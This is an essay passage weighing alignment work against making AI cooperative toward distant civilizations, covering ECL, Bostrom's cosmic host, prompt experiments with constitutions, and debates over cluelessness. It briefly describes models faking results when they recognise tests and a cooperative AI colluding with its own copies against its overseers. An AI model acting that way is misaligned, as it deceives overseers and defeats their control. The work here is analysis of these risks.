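Another trait is a willingness to compromise, which depends on how the AI values resources. With linear returns, an AI that gives up a tenth of its resources loses a tenth of what it wants. With square-root returns, it loses only about 5 percent, so it can offer other civilizations much better terms. An AI with increasing returns would prefer an even chance of getting everything to a guaranteed half, which makes conflict attractive. Finnveden adds that strongly diminishing returns could weaken an AI's motive to overthrow humans, if they had given it good reason to expect decent treatment. The AI's decision theory matters too, since ECL appeals mainly to evidential reasoners.

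Finnveden also mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of porous values. An AI with porous values wants, among other things, something that distant agents can supply very easily. For example, it might like copies of a certain pattern to exist in other parts of the universe. A distant civilization could make the copies with very few resources, which would give the AI a reason to do something for that civilization here. If each side has a relative influence of 10 percent, their benefit-to-loss ratios must multiply to more than 100 for a deal to benefit both. An AI that gains 200 units from the pattern for every unit the other side gives up can therefore make a deal even if it provides only one unit for each unit it loses. The AI's makers may not care about the pattern. They would gain only if other civilizations built porous AIs too, or if distant agents used their influence here for something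 that humans also value.

Some proposals address bargaining failures. Rash early commitments hurt an AI's partners as well as the AI, so Finnveden wants people to work out which facts about distant civilizations are safe to learn before rapid progress in AI reveals many of them. He also suggests surrogate goals as a defence against threats. The AI adopts an extra goal, such as preventing the manufacture of a useless object, so that anyone who wants to threaten it will threaten to make the object. If they carry out the threat, they harm the surrogate goal instead of the things the AI originally cared about.

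### How to build these traits in

To produce such an AI, developers would need to know how training shapes an AI's character. Finnveden proposes studying how training data, prompts and training methods affect traits like spite, and then choosing the methods that produce the best traits. This might work even if alignment fails. Corrigibility, a willingness to accept human correction, could be an unnatural trait that is very hard to instil, while some kinds of training might commonly produce AIs without spite.

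The traits have to last into situations where humans no longer have full control, and developers can't easily recreate those situations in training. Fine-tuning might produce good behaviour only in the kinds of cases developers can test. As a last resort, they could train several models under different conditions and deploy the one that does best in tests. Finnveden thinks this has a large chance of failing, partly because the models might know what the tests were for and fake the results.

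He considers all these schemes "significantly worse" than building an AI that is aligned and corrigible. He estimates that ECL might make work that broadly benefits distant civilizations 1.5 to 10 times as valuable, but he still sees cooperativeness in a misaligned AI as a backup plan. He is comparing outcomes, though, and an extra year of work on the backup could still achieve more if cooperativeness were much easier to influence than alignment.

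### Soto's model

*Comparing Alignment to other AGI interventions* (Soto, 2024) presents a simple model for comparing extra work on alignment with extra work on making AI cooperative. The model is largely based on unpublished work by Hjalmar Wijk and Tristan Cook. Every agent in it either has our values or doesn't, and is either cooperative or not. Alignment work makes an agent more likely to have our values. Cooperation work makes an agent better at trading and avoiding conflict. Soto treats cooperation work on AIs with our values separately from cooperation work on AIs without them. Each kind of work affects a single agent, usually Earth's AI, which controls only a fraction of all resources.

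Let *U*(best) be what our values get if bargaining goes as well as possible for the agents who hold them, and *U*(worst) what they get if it goes as badly as possible. The total is

*U* = *b* × *U*(best) + (1 − *b*) × *U*(worst),

where *b* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well bargaining goes. If the best outcome is worth 100 and the worst is worth 20, raising *b* by 0.01 adds 0.8 units. If failed bargaining leads to a destructive war worth −100, the same improvement adds 2 units. So the worse we expect conflict to be, the stronger the case for cooperation work.

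Soto then adds correlated civilizations to the model. One number measures our influence over civilizations that share our values, and another measures our influence over the rest. Each is the change in the probability that those civilizations act as we do. Soto calculates the value of our choice as evidence by multiplying each number by how common that kind of civilization is and by what the action achieves there. For example, evidence that other civilizations are making misaligned AIs cooperative is useful only where alignment fails.

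This requires knowing how many civilizations share our values, whereas the original model includes only the share of AIs that do. Let *F* be that share of AIs, *K* the share of civilizations, and *p* the chance that any civilization aligns its AI. Soto assumes that an AI misaligned with makers who have other values will have our values by luck with probability *F*. Then

*F* = *Kp* + (1 − *K*)(1 − *p*)*F*, which gives *K* = *pF*/[*p* − (1 − *p*)*F*].

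If 5 percent of AIs have our values (*F*) and alignment succeeds a tenth of the time (*p*), *K* is about 9 percent. But if failed alignment never produces our values by luck, *K* is *F*/*p*, or 50 percent. One assumption about how AIs acquire values can therefore change *K*, an important input, more than fivefold.

Our choice is also evidence about what others don't do, since a civilization that works on alignment has less effort left for cooperation. Soto roughly assumes that one unit of evidence for one kind of work is half a unit of evidence against each of the other two. In a large population, this assumption can't change the ranking if our influence is the same for all three kinds, because it multiplies each option's value by 1.5 and then subtracts the same amount from each.

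#### An illustrative case

A simpler example, loosely based on Soto's model and using invented numbers, shows what the ranking depends on. Suppose there are a million civilizations, one in twenty has values like ours, and each has a 50% chance of aligning its AI.

Alignment work makes success 1 percentage point more likely, and success is worth 99 units by a civilization's own values. We therefore gain 0.99 units for each civilization with our values that does this work. We gain nothing if a civilization with other values does it, because one AI that doesn't share our values replaces another.

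Cooperation work makes a misaligned AI 5 percentage points more likely to be cooperative. A cooperative misaligned AI gives other value systems 100 more units than an uncooperative one, and a twentieth of this, or 5 units, goes to values like ours. We therefore gain 0.5 × 0.05 × 5 = 0.125 units from each civilization that does the work, whatever its values.

On Earth alone, alignment work is about eight times as valuable as work on making AI cooperative towards other civilizations. Suppose our choice makes each civilization with our values 1 percentage point more likely to choose as we do, so that on average 500 more of them make the same choice. The table shows the result for different levels of relative influence over civilizations that don't share our values.

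| Relative influence | Civilizations with other values that follow us | Gain from alignment work | Gain from cooperation work |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0 | 495 | 63 |
| **10%** | 950 | 495 | 181 |
| **One third** | 3,167 | 495 | 458 |
| **100%** | 9,500 | 495 | 1,250 |

Cooperation work is more valuable than alignment work if relative influence is above about 36 percent, which is close to Finnveden's guess of one third for distant civilizations. This threshold depends little on how rare our values are, because rarer values would shrink the gains from both kinds of work by similar proportions. If only one civilization in a hundred shared our values, the threshold would be about 39 percent.

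Other inputs matter much more. If alignment had a 90 percent chance of success, cooperation work aimed at misaligned AIs would be worth only a fifth as much. The assumption that we gain nothing when aliens align their AIs also favours cooperation work. If an AI with the values of an evolved alien species were worth 5 units more to us than a misaligned one, then at a relative influence of one third, alignment work would gain us about 653 units and the threshold would rise to about 61 percent.

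Soto's own results are also mixed. Small correlations affected the calculation less than expected but still decided the ranking in many cases. Strong opinions about some inputs, such as how AIs come to have their values, could change the conclusions drastically. With a moderately wide range of inputs, cooperation work was competitive with alignment. Soto considers the estimates of bargaining success among the least well grounded, and doubts that one civilization's choice tells us much about others' choices, because it depends so much on that civilization's history.

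### The cosmic host

Bostrom has since given cooperativeness a larger role. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) uses "cosmic host" for the entity or group of entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. It might consist of advanced civilizations, superintelligent AIs, the builders of a simulation we live in, or a god. He thinks a host probably exists, since any one of these would be enough. Its members might follow shared norms, either because their values converged or because each chooses partly based on what it expects the others to choose.

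Bostrom argues that if such norms exist, we have both prudential and moral reasons to respect them. He compares us to a traveller who shares a sleeping compartment with several people who want the window open. She may have a moral reason to leave it open even if she is strong enough to close it against their wishes. He therefore wants any superintelligence we build to be a good cosmic citizen: modest, cooperative and respectful of the host's norms. The norms might let it use some of its resources for its own purposes, but it would not decide how much.

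Bostrom asks for more than ECL does, because he recommends deference rather than a bargain that serves our own values. He also suspects that approaching the host as a calculating maximizer might be wrong.

#### Whether the host would want alignment

Bostrom thinks the host plausibly cares more about whether a new AI is cooperative than about what its goals are. Cooperativeness might depend on the AI's decision theory and on how easily its goals are satisfied. Most people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 percent chance of a hundred. An AI with values that are linear in resources would be indifferent between the two, and would always have a use for more resources.

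If alignment failures tend to produce such resource-hungry AIs, the host might prefer us to solve alignment. But if nearly all failures, in every civilization, produce AIs with the same goal, and these AIs make up most of the host, the host might prefer us to fail, since our failure would give it another ally. If failures instead produce AIs with many competing goals, the host might again prefer us to succeed. We therefore can't use this idea to determine how much alignment matters without information about the host that we don't have.

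Bostrom also suggests that giving an AI easily satisfied goals, or other traits the host would like, might be technically easier than aligning it fully with human wishes. This is the closest he comes to arguing for putting cooperation first. He thinks the host would probably oppose delays that made it much more likely that we never build superintelligence. Without such delays, the host may prefer that we solve alignment, provided the aligned AI is friendly enough to the host.

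#### Doubts about the host

*What can we say about the cosmic host*, a March 2026 post on the LessWrong forum, examined five assumptions behind this idea. Advanced civilizations would have to be rational in some recognizable sense, able to coordinate across vast distances, and interested in what happens throughout the cosmos. Some of their preferences would also have to give us reasons to act, and a superintelligence would have to be able to discover those preferences. Each assumption depends on the ones before it. Even if each had a 70 percent chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all five are true would be only about 17 percent.

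Many civilizations might have no interest in setting norms. Some could blend into their surroundings, hide from possible enemies, or sleep for billions of years until a colder universe made computation more efficient. Others might impose their will on weaker neighbours, which the post counts as domination rather than a norm. We would then have prudential reasons to comply but weaker moral ones. Norms that arise without contact also require civilizations to be similar enough to predict one another, so the doubts about correlation in ECL apply to them too.

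The post nevertheless proposes a minimal set of norms that reflective, cooperative agents might share. Such agents would keep their beliefs accurate, give some weight to everyone whose welfare matters, prioritize preventing extreme suffering, cooperate in proportion to their correlation with others, and avoid irreversible mistakes. Many people would want an aligned AI to do most of this anyway. If the host's norms resembled this list, alignment and good cosmic citizenship would seldom conflict.

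A superintelligence that follows the host's norms might preserve humanity in return for our having built it, since our region might never contain such an AI without us. The post calls this idea half-baked. It works only if the AI cares about distant regions and sees its treatment of its creators as evidence about how other AIs treat theirs.

### Tests on language models

If cooperativeness is easier to influence than alignment, experiments on existing models might show it. The same writer ran some early experiments and reported the full results in *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI*. In these experiments, a constitution is a document in the model's prompt that describes how a superintelligence should behave.

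The starting point was 37 clauses based on an early constitution that the AI company Anthropic had published for its Claude models. Six simulated delegates, each with a different ethical outlook, proposed amendments to every clause. A language model then combined the amendments into two documents, one based on a 10 percent chance that the cosmic host exists and the other on a 90 percent chance. The second document drew explicitly on ECL.

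The writer then gave models 30 scenarios based on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myths. In each one, the model had to choose between putting human welfare first, reducing suffering, and following cosmic norms. Most models went through the scenarios three times under each condition. Without a constitution, Claude models tended to favour human welfare and OpenAI's GPT models favoured reducing suffering. Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose to follow cosmic norms 18 percent of the time, more often than the Claude or GPT models. This rose to 35 percent under the 90 percent constitution and fell to about 3 percent under the 10 percent one.

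Another constitution tested whether models were responding to the reasoning or just to talk of aliens. It mentioned neither aliens nor simulations and kept only the advice to choose policies that would work well if similar agents adopted them too. The table shows how many percentage points each constitution added to the share of cosmic answers.

| Model | 90 percent constitution | Decision theory only |
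|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 17 | 25 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 12 | 26 |
| **OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct** | 7 | 20 |

Removing the cosmic language made the effect larger, which suggests that these models were not responding only to that language. But the shorter constitution also left out a strict rule against severe suffering, which had pushed several models away from the cosmic answer in at least one scenario. On separate questions about Newcomb-like problems, the 90 percent constitution moved Gemini 3 Pro 29 points towards evidential reasoning but moved OLMo, an open model, in the opposite direction. OLMo's cosmic answers may therefore not reflect an understanding of the argument.

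Claude models changed less. The 90 percent constitution raised the share of cosmic answers by 10 points for Sonnet 4.5, 4 for Opus 4.5 and 3 for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.5 moved 18 points away from human welfare, but mostly towards reducing suffering. GPT-5.1 chose the cosmic answer less often than before.

The test had 30 scenarios, so a 3-point change is one scenario, and even Gemini 3 Pro's 17-point change is only about five. Language models wrote both the scenarios and the constitutions. The results are modest evidence that a prompt can shift some models' stated choices, and that developers' training limits the size of the shift. They are much weaker evidence about whether a cooperative disposition would survive in a superintelligence with real power. A model that chooses answers labelled as cosmic may also still be bad at bargaining.

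### Objections to putting cooperation first

Work on making AI cooperative could backfire. An AI that defers to a higher authority gives attackers a reason to impersonate that authority. This danger came up when the writer had copies of Gemini discuss Bostrom's paper. The copies also raised the possibility that the universe is hostile, in which case an AI that announced its friendliness might attract an attack. Such an attack could come only from civilizations within causal reach. But values that are open to outside influence would be risky even at a distance, because agents with terrible goals could exploit that openness as easily as anyone else. And an AI that readily cooperates with agents that reason as it does may also cooperate with its own copies against the humans who oversee them.

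In another conversation, Claude Opus 4.1 also raised a political objection. It described the cosmic host as a way to escape politics, because the idea lets people present a choice about humanity's priorities as obedience to a speculative entity. As the writer expected, the 90 percent constitution gave human welfare much less weight than the 10 percent one. Trading well with distant civilizations doesn't require valuing one's own side less, so someone could accept every argument for such trade and still reject a constitution like the 90 percent one.

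Perhaps the most important objection is that a well-aligned successor could decide on its own to cooperate. It would understand decision theory better than we do, and if cooperation benefited human values, it would want to cooperate. Alignment would then lead to cooperation, while a cooperative AI could still be misaligned.

One reason for doubt, from Bostrom, is that a successor that learned too much about its own position could lose some of its self-interested reasons to follow shared norms. *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent* adds that an AI's tendency to get into disastrous conflicts may depend on its values, decision theory and initial beliefs. If early choices fix the decision theory and initial beliefs, an AI with the right values could still bargain badly. The same piece grants that alignment work is probably more likely to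 prevent misalignment than work on such conflicts is to prevent them.

A misaligned superintelligence would also have strong reasons to become good at bargaining, and could probably learn how without human help. Cooperation work can therefore make a difference only through traits that the AI wouldn't correct on its own, such as spite or a commitment it has already made. If such traits are rare, or if training can't reliably remove them, the 5 percentage points in the illustrative case are too optimistic. If the figure is below about 2 points, alignment work would be more valuable even if we had as much influence over civilizations with other values as over those that share ours.

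## Whether the estimate has a definite sign

The comparisons so far have used single numbers for things nobody can measure, such as 1 percent for value overlap and one third for relative influence. Some philosophers think our evidence doesn't support single numbers in cases like these. If we use ranges instead, we may be unable to say whether an aligned successor is better than a misaligned one, or whether work on alignment does more good than harm.

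### Beliefs without single numbers

Someone with imprecise credences represents her beliefs with a set of probability distributions, because her evidence doesn't single one out. *A note against the maximality rule* (2026) gives the example of an agent whose probability that a pause in AI development would reduce existential risk is the whole range from 0.45 to 0.65. She thinks it would be arbitrary to prefer any number in that range to the others, so she isn't looking for a correct one.

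Her expected values are therefore ranges too. Suppose a pause is worth 100 units if it reduces the risk, which has probability *p*, and −100 if it doesn't. Its expected value is then 200*p* − 100, which runs from −10 to 30. Under the maximality rule, one option is better than another if and only if it has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set. By this rule, the pause is neither better nor worse than doing nothing, which is worth 0.

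The two options are incomparable, not equally good. If she were indifferent between them, a bonus of 1 unit for pausing would make her prefer it. But the bonus only moves the range to between −9 and 31, so she still can't rank them. The bonus would have to be more than 10 units to make pausing better.

Two options can be comparable even if their ranges overlap, because the rule compares them under one distribution at a time. A pause with the bonus is better than the same pause without it, although their ranges are almost identical. Similarly, if distant civilizations would do the same terrible or wonderful thing no matter who controlled Earth, our ignorance about it would widen the range for both successors without affecting the difference between them.

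In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) applied the rule to the priorities of effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible. He argued that many of their priority rankings are hard to reconcile with the rule, because the indirect effects of our actions are overwhelmingly important and inscrutable.

### A worked case

DiGiovanni goes further, arguing that for anyone who cares impartially about everything that happens, the ranges are too wide to justify ranking any option above any other. This argument is separate from his doubts about correlation and rests on unawareness. We have never thought of many of the ways our actions could affect the universe, and we understand others only in outline. For instance, a takeover by a misaligned AI could lead to futures of very different value.

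In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) divides each broad possibility into more specific versions, adds a category for everything nobody has thought of, and assigns values to the versions. He sees no principled way to settle how likely each one is, so he uses a set of probability distributions and gets a range of expected values. More thought may not narrow the range much, because the possibilities we have noticed are probably a biased sample, weighted toward those that interest us or that people around us discuss.

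He applies this to work on AI control, which develops safeguards meant to keep AI systems from doing serious harm even if they are misaligned. He calculates the work's value by multiplying how much it changes the probability of each kind of future by the value of that future, then adding up the results. The last two columns of the table show one of his examples.

| Who settles space from Earth | Range for change in probability | Range for value | Change in the example | Value in the example |
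|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rogue AI** | −0.02 to 0.01 | 0 to 1 | −0.02 | 0.7 |
| **Benevolent humans** | −0.005 to 0.01 | 0.2 to 2 | 0.01 | 2 or 0.2 |
| **Malevolent humans** | Whatever makes the changes add up to zero | −0.5 to 0.1 | 0.001 | −0.2 |
| **Any other outcome** | −0.021 to 0.026 | −0.2 to 1.5 | 0.009 | 0 |

The work gains 0.0058 units if the future under benevolent humans is worth 2, but loses 0.0122 units if that future is worth 0.2 and everything else stays the same. DiGiovanni says the numbers are "pulled out of thin air" and that this is the point, since nobody has grounds for narrower ranges.

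The table has no row for cooperation, but cooperation affects the numbers in it. DiGiovanni gives a wide range for benevolent humans partly because humans and AIs may differ greatly in how cooperative they are, and may also differ in how they approach philosophy and how much they reflect before fixing their values. He cites dealings with alien civilizations and acausal trade as further reasons to doubt that human expansion into space is better than expansion by a misaligned AI. Aliens also affect the last row, because they might settle the space if nobody from Earth did. *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness* argues that the usual case for cluelessness understates our uncertainty by leaving out what aliens would otherwise do.

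### Ranges for the value of alignment

On DiGiovanni's figures, a future under benevolent humans could be anywhere from 0.8 units worse to 2 units better than one under rogue AI, so even the value of having an aligned successor has no definite sign. This assumes that every combination of values is admissible, but DiGiovanni treats the values as independent only for simplicity. The difference is negative only if the human future is poor and the AI's future is good under the same distribution. Some reasons to expect a poor human future, such as hostile neighbours, would lower the value of the AI's future too.

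The next table adds ranges to the earlier accounting to show what would have to be true for cooperation to reverse the estimate's sign. The ranges are invented, and Earth's resources are again worth 100 units. An aligned successor gives 50 units to other civilizations in every row except the first. Value overlap is between 0 and 25 percent unless the table gives a higher limit.

| Assumption | Lowest value of alignment | Highest value of alignment |
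|---|---|---|
| **No cooperation** | 75 | 100 |
| **Alignment attracts 0 to 200 units of extra help** | 25 | 250 |
| **The same, but value overlap could be as high as 75 percent** | −25 | 250 |
| **The same as the second row, but a misaligned successor could attract up to 100 units more help for humanity's values than an aligned one** | −75 | 250 |
| **The same as the second row, but an aligned successor could lose up to 100 units through threats or conflict** | −75 | 250 |
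| **The same as the second row, but an aligned successor could waste up to 90 percent of what it keeps** | −20 | 250 |

In the second row, uncertainty about cooperation makes the highest value ten times the lowest but doesn't change the sign. As long as alignment doesn't reduce outside help or provoke losses, it is worth at least what the aligned successor keeps and uses well, minus what overlap provides under a misaligned one. With an overlap of 1 percent, alignment would be harmful only if the aligned successor gave away more than 99 of its 100 units and got nothing in return. The amount of help available, and how much of it would arrive with or without alignment, therefore affect only the size of the estimate.

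Each of the last four rows needs a stronger assumption. High overlap would mean that a misaligned AI's projects were worth nearly as much to us as our own, perhaps because the AI cooperated with many civilizations whose values we share. Mutual insurance might provide extra help to failed civilizations, but full insurance would only make success and failure equally good, and a civilization would ordinarily have no reason to insure itself so heavily that it would prefer to fail.

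Threats are a more plausible reason for a reversal. Anyone who threatened an aligned successor would threaten to do what humans most want to prevent, whereas a threat against a paperclip-maximizer would be about paperclips. Waste is also a plausible reason, as when Forethought's galaxy owners fail to coordinate. Under the maximality rule, one admissible distribution of any of these kinds makes the two successors incomparable, however unlikely it seems.

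Larger stakes don't reverse the sign by themselves. Suppose everything reachable from Earth is worth 100 units, influence over other universes is worth 900, and a misaligned AI is certain to obtain that influence. If its values overlap with humanity's by 1 percent, the outcome is worth 10 units by humanity's values, far less than the 100 from an aligned successor with no influence over other universes. If the overlap is 50 percent, the outcome is worth 500 units, and alignment is better only if an aligned successor has more than a 44 percent chance of obtaining the same influence.

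In DiGiovanni's table, alignment could also be worse than a rogue AI for a reason unrelated to cooperation. An AI that serves malevolent makers is aligned, but he thinks the resulting future might have negative value. If each future were worth the midpoint of its range, alignment would be better than a rogue AI only if it had more than about a 54 percent chance of putting benevolent humans in charge.

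### Good outcomes and useful projects

Even if an aligned successor is clearly better, a particular project may not increase the chance of getting one. DiGiovanni distinguishes outcome robustness, which requires a project's intended outcome to be good, from implementation robustness, which requires the project to achieve that outcome without side effects that outweigh it.

He uses the example in his table to illustrate a failure of outcome robustness, but side effects matter there too. The work lowers the probability of rogue AI by 2 percentage points but raises the probability of benevolent humans by only 1. Nearly all of the difference goes to futures worth nothing. The work therefore breaks even only if the future under benevolent humans is worth 1.42, about twice as much as the one under rogue AI. If it is worth 1, the work does harm, even though that future is 0.3 units better than the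 one under rogue AI.

Even if alignment is certain to have positive value, the value of work on alignment may not have a definite sign. Suppose alignment is certainly worth 99 units, but a project could change the probability of alignment by anything from −0.5 to 1 percentage points. The project's value then ranges from about −0.5 to 1 unit. DiGiovanni argues that the change could be negative because safety research might speed up AI capabilities, make companies complacent about misalignment, or draw people away from more useful work.

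Comparing two projects can be harder than judging either alone. In the earlier example, whether alignment work or work on making AI cooperative was more valuable depended on relative influence. Someone who can only place relative influence between 10 and 100 percent can tell that both projects are better than nothing, but not which is better.

### The case for best guesses

One response is to reject imprecise credences. Elga (2010), in *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, argues that perfect rationality requires precise credences, and challenges anyone who disagrees to provide a decision rule for people with imprecise ones. A pair of bets illustrates the difficulty. Suppose one bet wins $15 if a claim is true and loses $10 if it is false, while a second loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. Someone whose probability for the claim ranges from 0.2 to 0.8 may turn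 down each bet when offered, because its expected value is anywhere from −$5 to $10. Yet taking both guarantees her $5. A defender of imprecise credences can reply that she should compare whole plans, since taking both bets beats taking neither whatever the claim's probability.

Defenders of best guesses also argue that unawareness affects everyone, not only people trying to improve the distant future. A sandwich might kill you in some way you have never considered, but you eat it anyway. Predictions range in difficulty from dice to wars to the far future, and these defenders see no point in that range at which a guess stops being worth acting on.

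DiGiovanni accepts that the difference is one of degree. We know a lot about sandwiches, so any reasonable estimate of the immediate consequences will favour eating one, but reasonable estimates of our effect on the universe disagree even about whether it is good. In *Should you go with your best guess?*, he argues that the success of precise forecasts in areas such as geopolitics doesn't settle how precise our credences should be, especially in unfamiliar areas. That success is some evidence that people can weigh considerations they can't spell out. But unlike those forecasters, we will never learn whether our estimates of a distant civilization's response to our choices were right.

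A simpler defence is that the unknown considerations cancel out, so we can act on the ones we know. DiGiovanni thinks reasons we can't weigh against each other needn't balance exactly. Suppose someone is torn over whether a pause in AI development would reduce risk, after giving some weight to the 34,000 people who signed a letter supporting one. If her reasons balanced exactly, another 6,000 signatures should settle the question, which DiGiovanni finds implausible. Defenders of best guesses don't find this odd, because if the extra signatures are more than she expected, they are weak evidence for a pause, which is enough to break a tie.

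### Keeping the ranges but changing the rule

In August 2026, the EA Forum, a website for effective altruists, published replies to DiGiovanni from its essay competition as part of *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026). Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that the competition drew 76 essays and that the winners did not significantly change the judges' minds. Two of the three judges, DiGiovanni and Mogensen, had made the case for cluelessness themselves.

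The winning essay, Thornley's *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, accepts the maximality rule and argues that it still excludes some actions. Suppose you have no idea whether a claim is true, and you must choose one of three actions. The first saves 100 people if the claim is true, the second saves 100 people if it is false, and the third saves one person for certain. Neither of the first two is better than the third at every probability of the claim. But if you toss a coin to choose between the first two, you save 50 people in expectation whatever the probability. The rule therefore excludes saving just one. Thornley recommends choosing an action that is uniquely best under at least one probability distribution. In the comments, he conceded that his quick test for finding actions to exclude doesn't work.

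Jesse Clifton, the third judge, replied that being best under one distribution is very weak support for an option. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be uniquely best under one distribution and terrible under another. Thornley's rule has the same limitation here, since it could permit both working on alignment and whatever is best under a distribution on which alignment does harm.

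Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, rejects the rule because one distribution can rule out a preference that all the others support. He proposes that justification come in degrees. One of his illustrative measures divides the difference between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths, so a score of 1 means that the ranges just touch. For DiGiovanni's two futures, the score is (1.1 − 0.5)/(0.9 + 0.5), or about 0.43 in favour of benevolent humans.

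Clifton objects that adding the same background to both options can reverse this measure's ranking. In Vinding's own example, options A and B are worth (1, −1, −1, −1) and (0, 0, 0, −2) under four distributions, so A has the higher midpoint. Adding a background worth (−1, −1, 1, 1) to both options gives B the higher midpoint. Anyone who used the measure to judge alignment would therefore have to consider things that distant civilizations do whatever we choose, which ought to be irrelevant. Vinding replies that it may be reasonable for a comparison of total outcomes to depend on the background, and he doesn't firmly endorse this measure.

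DiGiovanni mainly worries that the ends of the ranges are too vague to show which option has the higher midpoint. If the range for benevolent humans ran from −1 to 2 instead of 0.2 to 2, its midpoint would equal that of rogue AI, and the score would fall to zero.

### Where judgment should stop

Buhler raises a different problem in *The Train to Arbitraryland* (2026). If we can trust our judgment when we understand the consequences well enough, and must suspend it when we don't, there should be a line between the two. He imagines a train that stops at a series of choices, each harder to assess than the last. Passengers should get off before their preferences become arbitrary, but they aren't told where that happens.

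The choice at the first stop is whether to press a button certain to cause human extinction. The choice at the next is whether to stop a superintelligent AI that is trying to wipe out humanity. The answer there is slightly less clear, because people who survived the attempt might become more careful, just as small fires can prevent larger ones. Later choices include whether to persuade the US government to take nuclear risks more seriously and, eventually, whether to recruit people to work on AI safety. Buhler's guide, Tony, gets off well before the first realistic choice but admits she can't say exactly where the border is.

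An unclear border doesn't show that realistic choices fall on the safe side, but Buhler argues that DiGiovanni still has to explain why all of them fall on the other side. One commenter objected that the early stops are easy only because their descriptions include the long-term consequences. If the button were merely labeled as causing a catastrophe, we would have to ask whether the label was true.

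The train also shows why the value of alignment may have a definite sign when alignment projects don't. A button that only replaced a misaligned successor with an aligned one would belong near the start of the line, and a grant to a safety organization would come much later. But the sign of the button's effect is less clear than at Buhler's first stop, because "aligned" could describe anything from a wise and cooperative society to a vindictive dictator.

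In *Cluelessness* (2026), DiGiovanni mentions arguments that mainstream work on existential risk can be justified without arbitrary judgments, but wants them made much more carefully. He adds that people who think only cautious steps, such as saving resources until we know more, can be justified this way should take those steps instead of funding more popular projects. Vinding favours building up resources and knowledge in this way, but DiGiovanni answers that these efforts also have large and poorly understood side effects.

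### Duties that don't depend on the total

Some moral duties may not require us to estimate the value of the whole universe. On one view, everyone who will exist has a claim not to suffer grave harm, but nobody has a claim to be created. Creating happy lives may be good, but no amount of that good can outweigh a claim. Our duty is then to avoid imposing foreseeable catastrophes on whoever lives in the future. To act on this duty, we need to understand how a harm would come about and how to make it less likely, but we don't need to know how many happy lives the universe might contain.

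An AI takeover that killed or injured people would violate their claims, so this view gives us a reason to prefer an aligned successor without adding up the value of distant galaxies. Most of the gains from cooperating with distant civilizations would no longer count, because nobody has a claim to them.

The view removes only some of the uncertainty. Inhabitants of distant civilizations also have claims, as would any conscious beings that a successor created. If an aligned successor's dealings with others could cause great suffering, that suffering would still count against it, and we might again be unable to say which successor was better. The view also implies that a painless extinction that everyone consented to would wrong nobody, which many people will find hard to accept. And someone who wants to prevent a takeover still has to show that her project makes one less likely, the issue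 with which DiGiovanni's doubts about AI control began.
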